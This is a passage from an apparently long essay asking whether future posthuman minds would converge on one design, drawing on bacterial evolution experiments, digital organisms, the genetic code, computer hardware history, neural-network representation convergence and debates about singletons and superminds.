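In another 2026 preprint listed by the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, Ascensao and other colleagues measured how useful early mutations were when their carriers were rare and when they were common. In about 80% of the pairs of strains they tested, the advantage changed with frequency, and in most contests it shrank as the mutant became more common. Some combinations of strains could not be ranked, because their results against a third strain predicted the wrong winner of a direct contest. A model that gives each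 strain one fixed score is therefore wrong for most of these pairs. An advantage can shrink and still be large enough to eliminate the rival, so these results don't mean that most pairs can coexist.

### Citrate and private droplets

The liquid in the flasks also contains plenty of citrate, which keeps iron available to the cells. *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present. Only one of the twelve populations has evolved the ability, after 31,000 generations. Its citrate users then coexisted with a lineage that couldn't use citrate. Caroline Turner and colleagues reported in 2023 that the citrate users released other compounds into the liquid, and both lineages evolved to consume them. The population had gone from one limiting food to at least five, some shared and some divided between the two lineages.

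The evolution of citrate use is the experiment's best evidence against the idea that separate lineages find the same solution. Twelve nearly identical populations had citrate available as an unused resource from the first day, but only one evolved the ability to use it. The bacteria were searching blindly, whereas a chemist could have learned about the citrate from the list of ingredients. The result shows that history can keep blindly evolving lineages different for a very long time, but it is weak evidence that designers would miss an equally large opportunity.

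Which traits evolve also depends on whether rivals share their food. Van Raay and colleagues took bacteria from one lineage of the experiment and grew them in droplets in oil, so that each cell and its offspring had their own supply. In the ordinary flasks, the lineage had become better at competing for glucose but produced fewer cells from it. In the droplets, the bacteria commonly evolved to absorb glucose more slowly and produce more cells, which would have made them poor competitors in a shared flask. Sixty thousand generations of competition hadn't made this reversal any harder. By analogy, minds with a secure energy supply may favour efficient machines, while minds that must take energy before a rival does may favour fast ones, even if both know the same physics.

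### Programs that copy themselves

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which self-copying programs share one memory and compete for processing time. Some programs evolved into parasites, which ran their neighbours' copying instructions instead of their own. Like the acetate eaters, the parasites had a niche only because others were present. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) cites Tierra as one of the first such systems to produce complex ecological phenomena. Tierra supports the claim that one substrate can carry several forms, but it is weaker evidence on whether those forms last, because a parasite that spreads too far runs out of hosts.

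Later researchers have mostly used Avida, in which each program has its own simulated processor and a place in an artificial world. A program copies itself into a neighbouring place, overwriting whatever was there, and the copying introduces random changes. *Does the Red Queen reign in the kingdom of digital organisms?* describes a set-up in which 5,000 programs descended from one handwritten ancestor and each offspring had an average of 0.75 miscopied instructions. If the errors are independent, about 47% of the offspring are perfect copies. The experimenter rewards programs for completing certain logical operations.

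When Avida programs have only one way to succeed, the fastest replicator comes to dominate until a faster one replaces it, as in the simplest model of selection, according to *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*. When programs can live on different resources, specialists can evolve. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* reports that the main cause of specialization in Avida was mutations that helped a program use one resource but harmed its use of another. This supports the condition that no single form does best everywhere, because a mutation that helped with one resource without harming the use of others would benefit a generalist just as much.

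Parasites have a less consistent effect on variety. *Forbidden versus permitted interactions* analysed 100 Avida communities of hosts and parasites that evolved under a broad range of conditions. The communities had 20 kinds of host on average, but some had 65 and at least one had only one. Leitl expected parasites to keep a population varied, which seems right for many of these communities but is clearly wrong for a few.

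Much of what happens in Avida depends on choices its builders made. They designed the instruction set so that any sequence of instructions is a valid program, though possibly a useless one, as *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* explains. This makes blind mutation far more productive than in ordinary software, where most random changes break the program. The programs also can't build a better processor or move to another kind of machine. If a civilization's minds could do both, a new hardware design might spread through all of them and remove the conditions that had kept them different. We therefore can't infer from Avida how long variety would survive such a change.

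### When the sturdier design wins

Avida also provided the first demonstrations of "survival of the flattest." At high mutation rates, populations of programs that copy themselves slowly but tolerate mutations tend to outcompete faster, more fragile ones, according to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*. Researchers later extended the experiments to viruses that infect bacteria. Slower, more tolerant populations also replace faster, more fragile ones beyond the error threshold.

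The name comes from picturing designs as points on a landscape in which height represents success. A fragile design sits on a narrow peak, where almost any change leads steeply downhill. A tolerant one sits on a broad, flatter peak. Harris works out the smooth case mathematically. Suppose a peak has height *h* and width *s*, mutations have a typical size *σ*, and a design has *d* independent traits. Solving his model shows that a population settled on the peak grows in each generation by a factor of

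$$h\,(1+\rho)^{-d/2},\qquad \rho=\frac{k+\sqrt{k^2+4k}}{2},\qquad k=\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

For designs with one trait, the table compares a narrow peak of height 1 with a peak ten times as wide and 0.7 high.

| Size of mutations | Growth on the narrow peak | Growth on the wide peak |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the narrow peak's width | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Equal to the narrow peak's width | 0.62 | 0.67 |

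Small mutations favour the higher peak, while large ones favour the wider peak, which tolerates mutations better. The more traits a design has, the smaller the mutations can be and still favour the wider peak. With ten traits, the wider peak is favoured by 0.67 to 0.61 when mutations are small and by about fifty to one when they are large.

This counts against the idea that selection always finds the best performer, but it does not support the argument for many forms. One type still takes over, and it is sturdier than the one that would win without errors. The effect may also be small for posthumans, because error correction can make copying errors so rare that even a type on a very narrow fitness peak is safe. But fragile designs have other disadvantages. If a machine works only when every part is almost exactly the right size, manufacturing faults would penalize it much as mutations penalize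 a fragile program. Designers who had to build in many places with imperfect factories might all prefer a tolerant design to the theoretical best.

### Rival programs in Core War

The experiments described so far relied on random mutation. Kumar and colleagues instead had a language model propose the changes, which is closer to how a mind would design its successors. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated memory, typically of 8,000 cells. Each warrior tries to make the others crash while it keeps running. Some copy themselves around the memory, some scatter instructions that halt any program that runs them, and some search for opponents before attacking.

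Each run began with one human-written warrior. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, then wrote and modified programs to produce a new warrior that did as well as possible against the first. In later rounds, each new warrior had to fight all the previous ones together. The researchers ran this process 96 times, each time from a different starting warrior, and tested the results against 317 human-written warriors that the system had not trained on.

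Evolving against a single opponent mostly produced narrow specialists. In a separate test against 294 human-written opponents, the evolved warriors collectively beat or tied 96.3% of them, but the average warrior beat or tied only 27.9%. With more rounds, the warriors became better all-rounders. Their results against the human-written opponents also grew more alike across independent runs, while their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence in behaviour but not in code resembles that of the *E. coli* populations, which altered the same genes with different mutations.

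The convergence was weak. It didn't appear in every run, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. On their fitted curve, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Part of the measured convergence may also be only in how well the warriors fought, because the researchers described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against the 317 opponents. Any two warriors that beat every opponent quickly would have nearly the same scores, even if one won by copying itself and the other by hunting.

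Some of the lasting variety in the code could also be only differences in wording. The researchers compared programs by using a language model to turn each program's text into a list of numbers, and these lists can differ even when the programs do much the same thing. On the other hand, every run used the same language model to propose changes, and its tendencies could have made both code and behaviour more alike than independent designers would have.

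Kumar and colleagues also looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles among their warriors, in which one beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. There were 77% fewer cycles when warriors fought all earlier opponents instead of only the latest. This suggests that a lineage tested against its past opponents is less likely to keep abandoning and rediscovering strategies. Minds that keep good records of past rivals might therefore settle on an all-round strategy more readily than bacteria, which meet only the rivals that are still alive.

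Variety nevertheless helped the search. Within each round, the system kept an archive of warriors that behaved differently, including many weak ones, and used them as starting points for further changes. When the researchers stopped preserving this variety, the search found worse warriors, especially in later rounds. A designer may therefore need many forms to find a good one, even if it intends to build only one.

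The procedure selected a single champion in each round, so it could not show whether several kinds of warrior would coexist if they could all keep reproducing. Kumar and colleagues propose experiments in which many programs evolve at the same time in a shared world, as microbes do.

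## What biochemistry and computer hardware have settled on

The microbes and programs in those experiments could not change their substrate, but over the longer histories of life and computing, the substrate could have turned out differently. All known cells store hereditary information in nucleic acids and translate it by nearly the same code, and millions of species share this chemistry. Nearly all computers use silicon transistors, and they run an even greater variety of programs. Both histories resemble Leitl's picture of many forms on one substrate, but they support the argument for a best design only if each substrate became common because it was the best.

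### One code in every cell

A cell reads the RNA copy of a gene three letters at a time. RNA has four letters (U, C, A and G), so there are 64 three-letter words, called codons. Each codon stands for one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or marks the end of the protein. The genetic code is the table that pairs codons with their meanings. Most amino acids have several codons, and similar amino acids tend to have similar codons.

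*The Origin of the Genetic Code* (Crick, 1968) compares two extreme explanations for why all organisms share the same genetic code. One is that each amino acid physically fits its own codons, so the code could not have been different. The other, the "frozen accident", is that the pairings arose largely by chance and then became fixed, because once cells had many well-adapted proteins, changing the meaning of any codon would have damaged many of them at once.

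If the chemical explanation were right, life that arose elsewhere from the same molecules would use the same genetic code. Koonin (2017), in *Frozen Accident Pushing 50*, finds the evidence for this explanation unconvincing. Experimenters had shown that amino acids have a statistically significant affinity for their triplets in only five of 20 cases, and the results that fit the theory involve complex amino acids that probably didn't exist when the code began.

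Natural selection might instead have picked the code because it limits the damage from errors. Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, tested how well it does so. For every codon, they made every possible change of one letter and compared the original and resulting amino acids by polar requirement, a measure of how an amino acid interacts with water. They averaged the squared differences, so a low score means that errors tend to substitute a similar amino acid. They then shuffled the 20 amino acids among the natural code's blocks of codons a million times and scored each shuffled code. With all errors equally likely, the results were as follows.

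| Letter changed | Random codes that beat the natural one, out of a million |
|---|---|
| Any of the three | 114 |
| First | 2,964 |
| Second | 221,633 |
| Third | 88 |

The natural genetic code is unremarkable at protecting against errors in the second letter of a codon. But cells seldom misread that letter, and when they do, they mostly confuse it with the letter closest to it in size and shape. When Freeland and Hurst weighted the errors to reflect this, only one of a million random codes beat the natural one.

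The weights came from limited experiments, and Freeland and Hurst called them rather crude. The weights also reduce the penalty where the natural code is weakest, so the exact figure depends heavily on them. *On the efficiency of the genetic code after frameshift mutations* also criticizes the error data but still finds that the code outperforms more than 99.99% of a million random codes.

Even so, a code can beat almost all the alternatives without being the best. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to shuffle 20 amino acids among 20 blocks, so if one in a million is better than the natural code, there are more than two trillion better codes. According to *Evolution of the genetic code*, a series of simple swaps between amino acids would improve the natural code. Koonin places it roughly halfway between an average random code and the nearest local optimum.

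Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026), in *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, judge the code more favourably because they use a different test. A code that only limited errors would assign every codon to the same amino acid, and no cell could survive with it. They therefore also scored how well the number of codons for each amino acid matches the amount that organisms use, with data from 28 species. By the combined score, the natural code is close to an optimum. However, the ancestors of those species used this code for billions of years, and their proteins may have adapted to it. Seo and colleagues reduce this problem by using direct measurements of protein abundance for 13 of the species, but they acknowledge that they can't eliminate it.

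Error resistance may also have arisen as a by-product of how the code grew. Crick supposed that the code began with a few amino acids and added others. A new amino acid would have done least harm by taking over codons from a similar one, so similar amino acids would have ended up with similar codons even without selection for error resistance. *Exceptional error minimization in putative primordial genetic codes* (Novozhilov and Koonin, 2009) treats selection and a by-product as rival interpretations of this pattern. *Load minimization of the genetic code* (Freeland and Hurst, 1998) argues that history alone doesn't explain the pattern.

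### A sample of one

Crick saw no reason to believe that the genetic code was the best possible. He suggested that it might be "frozen at a local minimum which it has reached by a rather random path". To explain why every organism has the same code, he assumed that all life descends from a single organism or one closely interbreeding population.

Bacteria and oaks share a genetic code because they inherited it from a common ancestor. They would share one even if a trillion other codes would have worked equally well, so Earth's millions of species provide only one observation of how a code gets chosen. A second origin of life would be much more informative. If its code used the same amino acids and blocks of codons, random pairing would have about a 1 in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ chance of matching ours exactly. A match would strongly suggest a common cause, though biologists would first have to rule out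 that meteorites had carried microbes between the two worlds.

Crick also asked why several codes hadn't emerged and survived. He thought it "rather glib" to reply that several did and the best one won. Koonin favours an explanation that Kalin Vetsigian, Carl Woese and Nigel Goldenfeld published in 2006. They proposed that early cells exchanged genes extensively, and a gene is useless to a cell that reads it by a different code. In their simulations, which began with a random collection of codes, the variety of codes increased without gene exchange, but only a few codes survived when cells exchanged genes. Later models with finite populations ended with a single code over a range of exchange rates.

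If this is right, cells came to share a genetic code for much the same reason that computer users adopt a common file format. A shared code gave cells access to each other's genes, whether or not it was the best code. This process makes lineages alike only if they are in contact, so it gives no reason to expect the same code on another planet.

The code has also changed very little since. Koonin cites a survey of 23 variant codes, all of which reassign only one or two codons, typically rare ones. Bacteria engineered with larger changes survive, which Koonin takes as a sign that codes might not differ dramatically in fitness and that the main obstacle to switching is the unfit intermediate stages. Seo and colleagues emphasize that recoded organisms grow less well. That is compatible with Koonin's view, because an organism whose proteins evolved under one code would probably suffer at first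 even if it switched to a better one.

An independent form of life might still share some of our ingredients. Ten of the 20 amino acids in our proteins turn up both in meteorites and in experiments that imitate the chemistry of the early Earth, and the most common of these take the least energy to make. A second origin of life could plausibly use glycine and alanine because they were already available. The two forms of life would then be alike because physics supplied both with the same materials, long before natural selection could have led either to a best design.

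### Replaying the tape

The genetic code is a single case, but eyes, wings and body shapes have evolved many times, and biologists have used them to debate how much of evolution would happen again. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the history of life and wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again." Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, argued that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable. He based this on cases such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, whose common ancestor had no such eyes.

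*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews attempts to run Gould's experiment on a small scale. Some researchers start identical populations in identical conditions. Others first let populations evolve apart in different environments, then move them to the same one to see how much their earlier histories matter. The populations usually end up similar in overall performance, less similar in physical traits and least similar in their genes. Populations that perform equally well where they evolved often perform differently elsewhere. Blount and colleagues conclude that closely related lineages tend to evolve in similar ways, while lineages with longer separate histories more often evolve different solutions.

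Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find and dig out grubs in dead wood. A woodpecker uses its beak, while the aye-aye gnaws a hole with its teeth and reaches in with a long, thin finger. The two animals converged on a way of life but evolved different tools for it, because neither has the body parts the other uses.

The octopus eye is a better case for convergence, since light bends the same way for every animal and a lens is a good way to form an image. But octopuses and vertebrates inherited the same genetic code and some of the same genes for building light-sensitive organs, so even this example is only partly independent. It is also hard to know how often convergence fails, because people notice two similar eyes more easily than an opportunity that one lineage took and another missed, as with citrate in Lenski's flasks. In WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*,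 Losos says both outcomes are common, and biologists should stop collecting examples of each and ask why convergence occurs in some cases and not others.

Civilizations that arose independently would have longer separate histories than any two animals on Earth. If they changed only by blind evolution, these results would give little reason to expect them to use the same machinery. However, designers can abandon an inherited body plan and build parts their ancestors never had.

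### From relays to silicon

Designers have changed the basic switch in computer hardware several times. Konrad Zuse's Z3, completed in Berlin in 1941, used relays, in which an electromagnet moves a metal contact. It ran at about five steps a second. Vacuum tubes switch faster because they control a stream of electrons and have no moving parts. ENIAC, completed in the United States in 1945, used about 18,000 tubes and could do 5,000 additions a second. But tubes need a heated filament, so they use a lot of power and burn out.

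Transistors, which Bell Labs invented in 1947, do the same job inside a solid. Early computers mostly used the bipolar type, in which a small current controls a larger one. The fastest bipolar circuits draw current even when nothing changes. Almost every chip now uses a design called CMOS, which pairs two kinds of transistor so that one blocks the current whenever the other lets it through. CMOS circuits therefore use most of their power when they switch.

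For decades, speed alone was a poor guide to whether CMOS or bipolar circuitry would prevail. CMOS was slower at first and was used early on in watches and calculators, where low power mattered more. As engineers shrank the transistors, they became faster and cheaper, and their low power use let engineers pack far more of them together. In the mid-1990s IBM moved its mainframes, the descendants of System/360, from bipolar chips to CMOS. The first CMOS models were slower than the best bipolar ones, but later models overtook them within a few years.

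Other materials have beaten silicon in some respects. Superconducting switches are extremely fast and use little energy, but they work only within a few degrees of absolute zero, and IBM ended a large project on them in 1983. Electrons move faster in gallium arsenide than in silicon, and the supercomputer designer Seymour Cray built a company around it, but the company went bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide wafers are fragile and, unlike silicon, don't form a good insulating layer when they oxidize.

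The rivals also had to compete with silicon that kept improving. If silicon doubles in speed every two years, it is 32 times as fast after ten. A new material that is ten times as fast as today's silicon but takes ten years to develop would therefore be slower than silicon by the time it was ready. Silicon improved so quickly partly because chip makers sold huge numbers of chips and invested the income in better factories, an advantage no newcomer had.

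Silicon's success reflects both its physical properties and the money behind it. In *The Future of Computation* (2005), Patel argued that the semiconductor industry grew so fast that digital electronic circuits pushed aside competing models of computing, and computer scientists almost forgot they had made a choice. He thought historical and subjective choices had often determined which physical systems people used for computing.

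Other choices have a firmer basis. Patel explains that computers use two states per element instead of ten because two states can sit further apart within a device's limited voltage range, so noise is less likely to turn one into the other. Two states also need simpler rules for arithmetic. Three states would be slightly better if the measure were the hardware needed to represent a large number. If an element with *r* states takes *r* units of hardware, the total is proportional to *r*/ln *r*, which is about 5% lower for three states than for two.

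Engineers at Moscow State University built Setun, a computer with three-state logic, in 1958, and a factory made about 50 of them. The Soviet Union came closest to providing a second history of computing, though its engineers knew a good deal about Western work. In the late 1960s its government decided to copy IBM's System/360, largely to gain access to the software written for it. Soviet and Western computers then became more alike, but because this came from copying and compatibility, it is little evidence of what an isolated civilization would have built.

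### How an early lead can decide

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models people choosing between technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. The best-known version of the model, from 1989, has two technologies and two kinds of customer.

Suppose that half of all customers prefer design A by just under 20 units of value and the other half prefer design B by just under 10. Every sale of a design adds one unit to its value for all later customers, and customers arrive in random order. At first they all buy the design that suits them, so the gap between A's sales and B's goes up or down by one each time. If A gets 10 sales ahead, even people who would have preferred B buy A, and A makes every sale from then on. If B gets 20 ahead, it takes the whole market instead. The chance of this is

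$$P(B) = \frac{10}{10+20} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A suits customers better on average, but it loses a third of the time. The contest takes 200 sales on average, and no one can tell beforehand from the two designs which will win. If a hundred isolated civilizations each ran this contest, about 67 would end up with A and 33 with B, and an observer inside any one of them would see only the winning design.

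Arthur found that the outcome can be inefficient even when every individual chooses rationally. It can also be hard to reverse, because each sale makes the leader more attractive. Customers may strengthen the effect by choosing whatever they expect others to choose. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of railway track width. A width is more valuable to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use it. In British trials in 1845, trains on the Great Western Railway's wide track outperformed those on the narrower track. But the narrower track already covered far more miles, and the Great Western gave up the last of its wide track in 1892.

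Early cells that exchanged genes benefited from sharing a genetic code, much as connected railways benefit from sharing a track gauge. So the uniformity of the genetic code and of silicon chips doesn't prove that either is optimal.

Arthur's mechanism also has limits, because a newcomer can displace the incumbent if its advantage is larger than what the incumbent has gained from its users. Tubes displaced relays in computers because they were about a thousand times as fast, and transistors displaced tubes even though manufacturers had already invested heavily in tubes. An early lead may explain why silicon prevailed over a slightly better material, but that lead probably wouldn't have protected silicon from a material that was a thousand times better and as easy to manufacture.

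### Specialized chips

For several decades most computers used general-purpose processors, partly because these improved so fast. If general chips double in speed every two years, a specialized chip that starts out ten times as fast keeps its lead for less than seven years. If doubling takes eight years, the lead lasts nearly 27 years, which gives its makers much longer to recover the design costs. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argued in 2021 that slower progress was fragmenting computing for this reason. Sales of general chips once paid for improvements that attracted more buyers. As some users leave for specialized chips, makers of general ones have less money for improvements, which gives the remaining users more reason to leave.

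Artificial intelligence provided the largest market for specialized chips. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processors, built for video games, were already good at this. Google then designed a chip specifically for it and began using the chip in 2015. An ordinary processor repeatedly fetches numbers from memory, whereas Google's chip fetches each number once and passes it through a grid of 65,536 multipliers, which use it in many multiplications. Several other companies have since designed AI chips, which differ in how much memory they have and how their parts are connected.

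Some designs differ more from the ordinary processor. Photonic chips use light for part of the calculation or to carry data between chips. Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which send a signal only when something happens, so parts of the chip can stay idle. Reversible chips are designed to recover the energy that an ordinary circuit turns into heat at each step, which Bennett's theory suggests is possible. Designers have to trade speed, energy, reliability and size against one another, and Patel argued that prioritizing these differently leads to different languages and hardware for the same task.

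Most of these chips still come from factories that make ordinary silicon chips. Neuromorphic and reversible designs commonly use CMOS transistors, and many photonic chips guide light through silicon. So computing has recently diverged in architecture while keeping much the same material and manufacturing process. A new architecture can use existing factories, whereas a new material may need new ones.

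Quantum computing has not even settled on a material. Its developers are working with superconducting circuits, trapped ions, neutral atoms and light, among others, and none has replaced the rest. The field may also arrive at uniform hardware once one kind attracts most of the investment, but young technologies like this one don't normally have a single substrate.

If general-purpose hardware stopped improving near the physical limits, faster general-purpose chips would no longer overtake specialized designs. That would favour many architectures over one, as long as each had enough work to justify building it. A material that could rearrange its own circuits for each task would weaken the incentive to build separate architectures.

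### What different networks learn

AI software has so far become more general, while AI hardware has become more specialized. A few years ago some researchers expected AI systems to specialize as they improved. There is also some evidence that different systems come to represent the world in similar ways.

A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and then computes with that list. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested it by measuring whether different networks place the same items close together.

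With 1,000 captioned pictures, one can run such a test by listing each picture's ten nearest neighbours in one network and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the other, then counting how many items appear on both lists. Unrelated networks would share only about 0.1 neighbours per picture on average, so an overlap of three or four would be a clear sign of similarity.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) gives two possible reasons for convergence. The usual training method may favour simple solutions, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. The second reason resembles the argument for a best design, because a mind that has to do everything can be built in fewer ways. According to the paper, it is unclear how far the convergence hypothesis holds, but most results show some convergence among models trained for similar tasks.

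*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only when researchers count shared neighbours, and that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging towards. Two maps of a city can show the same houses next door to each other but put whole districts in different places. Counting neighbours would rate these maps as nearly identical, but comparing long distances would reveal the difference. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise distinguishes shared structure from shared geometry.

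A stricter test, called stitching, joins the early part of one network to the later part of another and checks whether the combination works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) recommends it for checking whether two networks' representations are interchangeable. The paper is about networks that predict how actions change the environment, and notes that researchers had hardly examined the hypothesis for them. These networks are closer to what a posthuman would need than networks that only label pictures.

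*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a method that builds a separate set of coordinates from each person's brain scans. It then searches for a rotation that turns one person's coordinates into another's, without using information about which images correspond. The paper reports recovering a shared space. But people have similar brains and similar lives, so a match between them is weak evidence about very different minds. A match between a brain and a silicon network would be stronger evidence because the substrates differ, although language models learn from text that people wrote.

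The networks aren't independent of one another either. Many have similar architectures and are trained in nearly the same way on overlapping collections of internet text and images. Their similarity may reflect the structure of the world, the habits of one industry, or both. A better test would compare networks with different designs trained on unrelated data, ideally from different senses.

Similar representations also don't imply similar goals. Two chess programs could represent every position identically, with one built to win and the other to lose. The evidence therefore supports, at most, convergence in how minds represent the world, which was always more plausible than Yudkowsky's early view that goals converge too.

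### A different answer every ten years

Yudkowsky distrusted Leitl's quantum dots because every decade has its own favourite technology. He said, half joking, that he might accept "wormhole computing", because it wouldn't sound obsolete until somebody knew how to do it. The favourite has kept changing. People had similar hopes for carbon nanotubes and graphene in the 2000s, and have since had them for quantum computers, although these are expected to help with only certain kinds of problem.

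The hardware people use has changed much less than the forecasts. Most computers in 1998 ran on CMOS silicon, and most still do. Silicon circuits use thousands of times more energy per operation than Landauer's limit requires for erasing a bit, so there could be a much better technology that no one has learned to manufacture. Silicon's continued use therefore doesn't show that it is close to the best.

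The whole record also covers less than a century and a single, closely connected industry. In 1950 every working electronic computer used vacuum tubes, even though tubes were not the best possible hardware. Within three years, engineers in Manchester had switched on a computer made with transistors.

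## Central control, distance and independent civilizations

Cells came to share a genetic code, and computer makers came to use silicon, without anyone in overall control. A singleton could impose a common standard on posthumans, or forbid one. It could also stop natural selection among the minds it governed by allowing each of them one successor of its own kind. If it also used an archive to replace minds lost by accident, many kinds could persist without niches to protect them. Central control could therefore preserve variety as easily as abolish it, depending on what the singleton wanted.

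### What competition might remove

Bostrom argued for such control in *The Future of Human Evolution*, an essay he began in 2001 and finished in 2004. He doubted that evolution tends to produce better things, and described two futures in which minds become more intelligent while everything people value disappears.

The first begins with uploads, which are human minds running as computer programs. Once engineers can separate an upload's faculties, a mind can rent skill at arithmetic or negotiation instead of maintaining its own. Faculties built to a common standard work together more easily and so earn more. The economy might eventually consist of specialized modules trading with one another, with no complete mind among them and perhaps nobody conscious.

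In the second future, conscious minds survive but do nothing except work. Bostrom listed activities that give human life much of its value, including humour, love, art, friendship and sport. Some of these may have spread because they advertised health or talent to possible mates. Minds that could inspect each other's code could judge ability with fewer resources, and any that gave up activities such as dancing could use the resources saved to copy themselves. Bostrom called minds that keep such activities "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing.

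Even slightly slower growth would be enough to displace eudaemonic minds. Suppose they spend a little on pleasure and increase their resources by 4.5% per generation, while minds that only work manage 5%. If the workers start with 1% of all resources, they have half after about 960 generations. A mind can't prevent this by keeping its own hobbies, nor can a country by protecting eudaemonic minds, because each would grow more slowly than its competitors. Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which minds succeed.

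The policy could be mild. In this example, a tax of just under 0.5% per generation on the workers' resources would equalize growth. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a democratic world government, or even a shared moral code that includes its own enforcement, so it needn't be a dictator. But the singleton would have to tell the two kinds of mind apart and tax the workers everywhere, indefinitely. If workers with a millionth of all resources escaped the tax, they would hold half of all resources after about 2,900 generations. The singleton would also have to act before colonists got out of reach, and keep the loyalty of its own officials and machines, which might be able to copy themselves too.

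Michael Wilson, a contributor to the SL4 list, agreed that the danger came from competition within a civilization and not from aliens. He thought meaningful competition would continue even under a controller that stopped minds from harming each other, unless the controller also kept minds with humanlike experience apart from those without it. He saw no harm in inefficiency once the problem of competition was solved, because it would only make things take longer.

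The least certain step is the assumption that experience and pleasure reduce success. Jeff Medina had objected on the same list that removing conscious experience would gain nothing of value, since blind people are not fitter than sighted ones. Wilson replied that human experience depends on poor access to one's own thinking, so a mind designed for correct reasoning would use the same computing power better. Medina's example is about losing a sense and doesn't really address this, but Wilson had no experiment to support his claim. If enjoyment is a good way to motivate a flexible mind, competition might preserve at least some of it.

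### Leitl's objections

In May 2002 Leitl called singleton scenarios "unphysical". He thought most attempts by human designers would produce a machine that did nothing, most of the others would explode into a "Blight" (a destructive superintelligence in a Vernor Vinge novel), and a tiny fraction might be stable for a while. A singleton would have to end Darwinian evolution and then keep it from starting again, which he considered even harder.

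By June Leitl was calling singletons "highly improbable". He asked anyone who predicted an end to selection to propose a specific mechanism. Without one, he expected selection to favour minds that copy themselves quickly and with few resources while free matter remained. Once all the matter was claimed, a mind could multiply only by taking resources from others, so individuals would live much shorter lives than futurists usually assume. Owners could agree to respect each other's property, but they would need some way to punish thieves, and a system strong enough to do that everywhere would be close to a singleton.

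Leitl also objected that central control would need too much computing power. Yudkowsky had imagined a "Sysop", a mind that would manage a civilization's resources roughly as an operating system manages a computer's. Leitl argued that even for short-term decisions, the Sysop would have to simulate many possible futures for its subjects in great detail. Yudkowsky asked him for numbers to support this.

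A rough calculation supports Leitl's objection if the controller tries to foresee everything. To follow 1,000 possible futures for every subject in full detail, as fast as the subjects live, it would need 1,000 times their combined computing power, leaving them about 0.1% of the total. But ordinary operating systems stop one program from writing in another's memory by checking each request, without predicting what the program will do. A controller could limit copying in the same way if it could see all the copying. It would need detailed predictions only to prevent harm that arises from many steps that each look innocent. Leitl's objection is therefore stronger against a singleton that promises complete safety than against one that only restricts reproduction.

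### One controller with many specialists

A singleton might not need independent subjects. If general intelligence allowed one mind to copy every rival's strategy, the winner could build a specialist for each task, with only the abilities the task requires. It probably would not fill its territory with identical copies of itself. In such a system, called a supermind, one controlling agency sets the specialists' goals, owns their resources and decides whether they may change or reproduce. Some parts of a supermind might be stored skills rather than minds, which it loads when it needs them, as a program loads functions from a library.

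A human body works in a similar way. It has tens of trillions of cells of hundreds of types, and a nerve cell and a liver cell differ in shape much more than many species of bacteria do. Yet both carry nearly the same genome, and neither can live on its own for long. Only eggs and sperm can leave descendants that outlive the body. Damaged cells often destroy themselves, and immune cells kill many that don't. Cancer begins when a cell escapes these controls and keeps multiplying.

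A cancer normally dies with its host, but several thousand years ago one became contagious in dogs, and its cells still spread from dog to dog as an independent lineage. A specialist that escaped from a supermind could found a new lineage in the same way. The controller would see this escape as a failure of its safeguards, even if the specialist only wanted to run its own life.

Whether a supermind is one form or many depends on what makes an individual independent. One test is how much more information someone who knew everything about the controller would need to describe a specialized worker. If the controller builds a million workers from 1,024 stored templates, ten bits identify each worker's template. Workers become less predictable as they learn on the job, but the controller can merge what they have learned into its own memory. A second test is whether the controller could rewrite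 the worker. A controller could edit any worker it was able to reach, whereas a government can imprison people but can't yet edit their memories.

By these tests, a supermind can contain many kinds of machine but only one independent individual. Anyone who fears that a single kind of mind might turn out to be bad should count a supermind as one, because a fault in the controller's goals would affect every specialist. It also counts as one for the argument that selection produces many forms, because its specialists don't compete to reproduce. Someone who values variety for its own sake could reasonably count many, although the controller could abolish that variety at any time.

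A supermind would have less reason to absorb outsiders if their independence brought benefits it could not reproduce internally. Independent minds might explore ideas that a supermind would not have thought worth trying. It could imitate this by giving some specialists temporary freedom and reabsorbing them later, but if it had chosen their goals and methods, they might share its blind spots. Several superminds could also coexist if none could profitably conquer or merge with the rest.

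### Sixteen years from the Sun to the Earth

Control also becomes harder with distance. The essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* treats the speed of thought as a basic parameter of a civilization's future, much as temperature is for a planet. The faster a mind thinks, the slower light seems to it. Light takes 499 seconds to travel from the Sun to the Earth, which would feel like almost sixteen years to a mind running a million times faster than ours.

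| One-way signal | Actual delay | At 1,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes | 15 days |
| Sun to Earth | 8.3 minutes | 6 days | 16 years |
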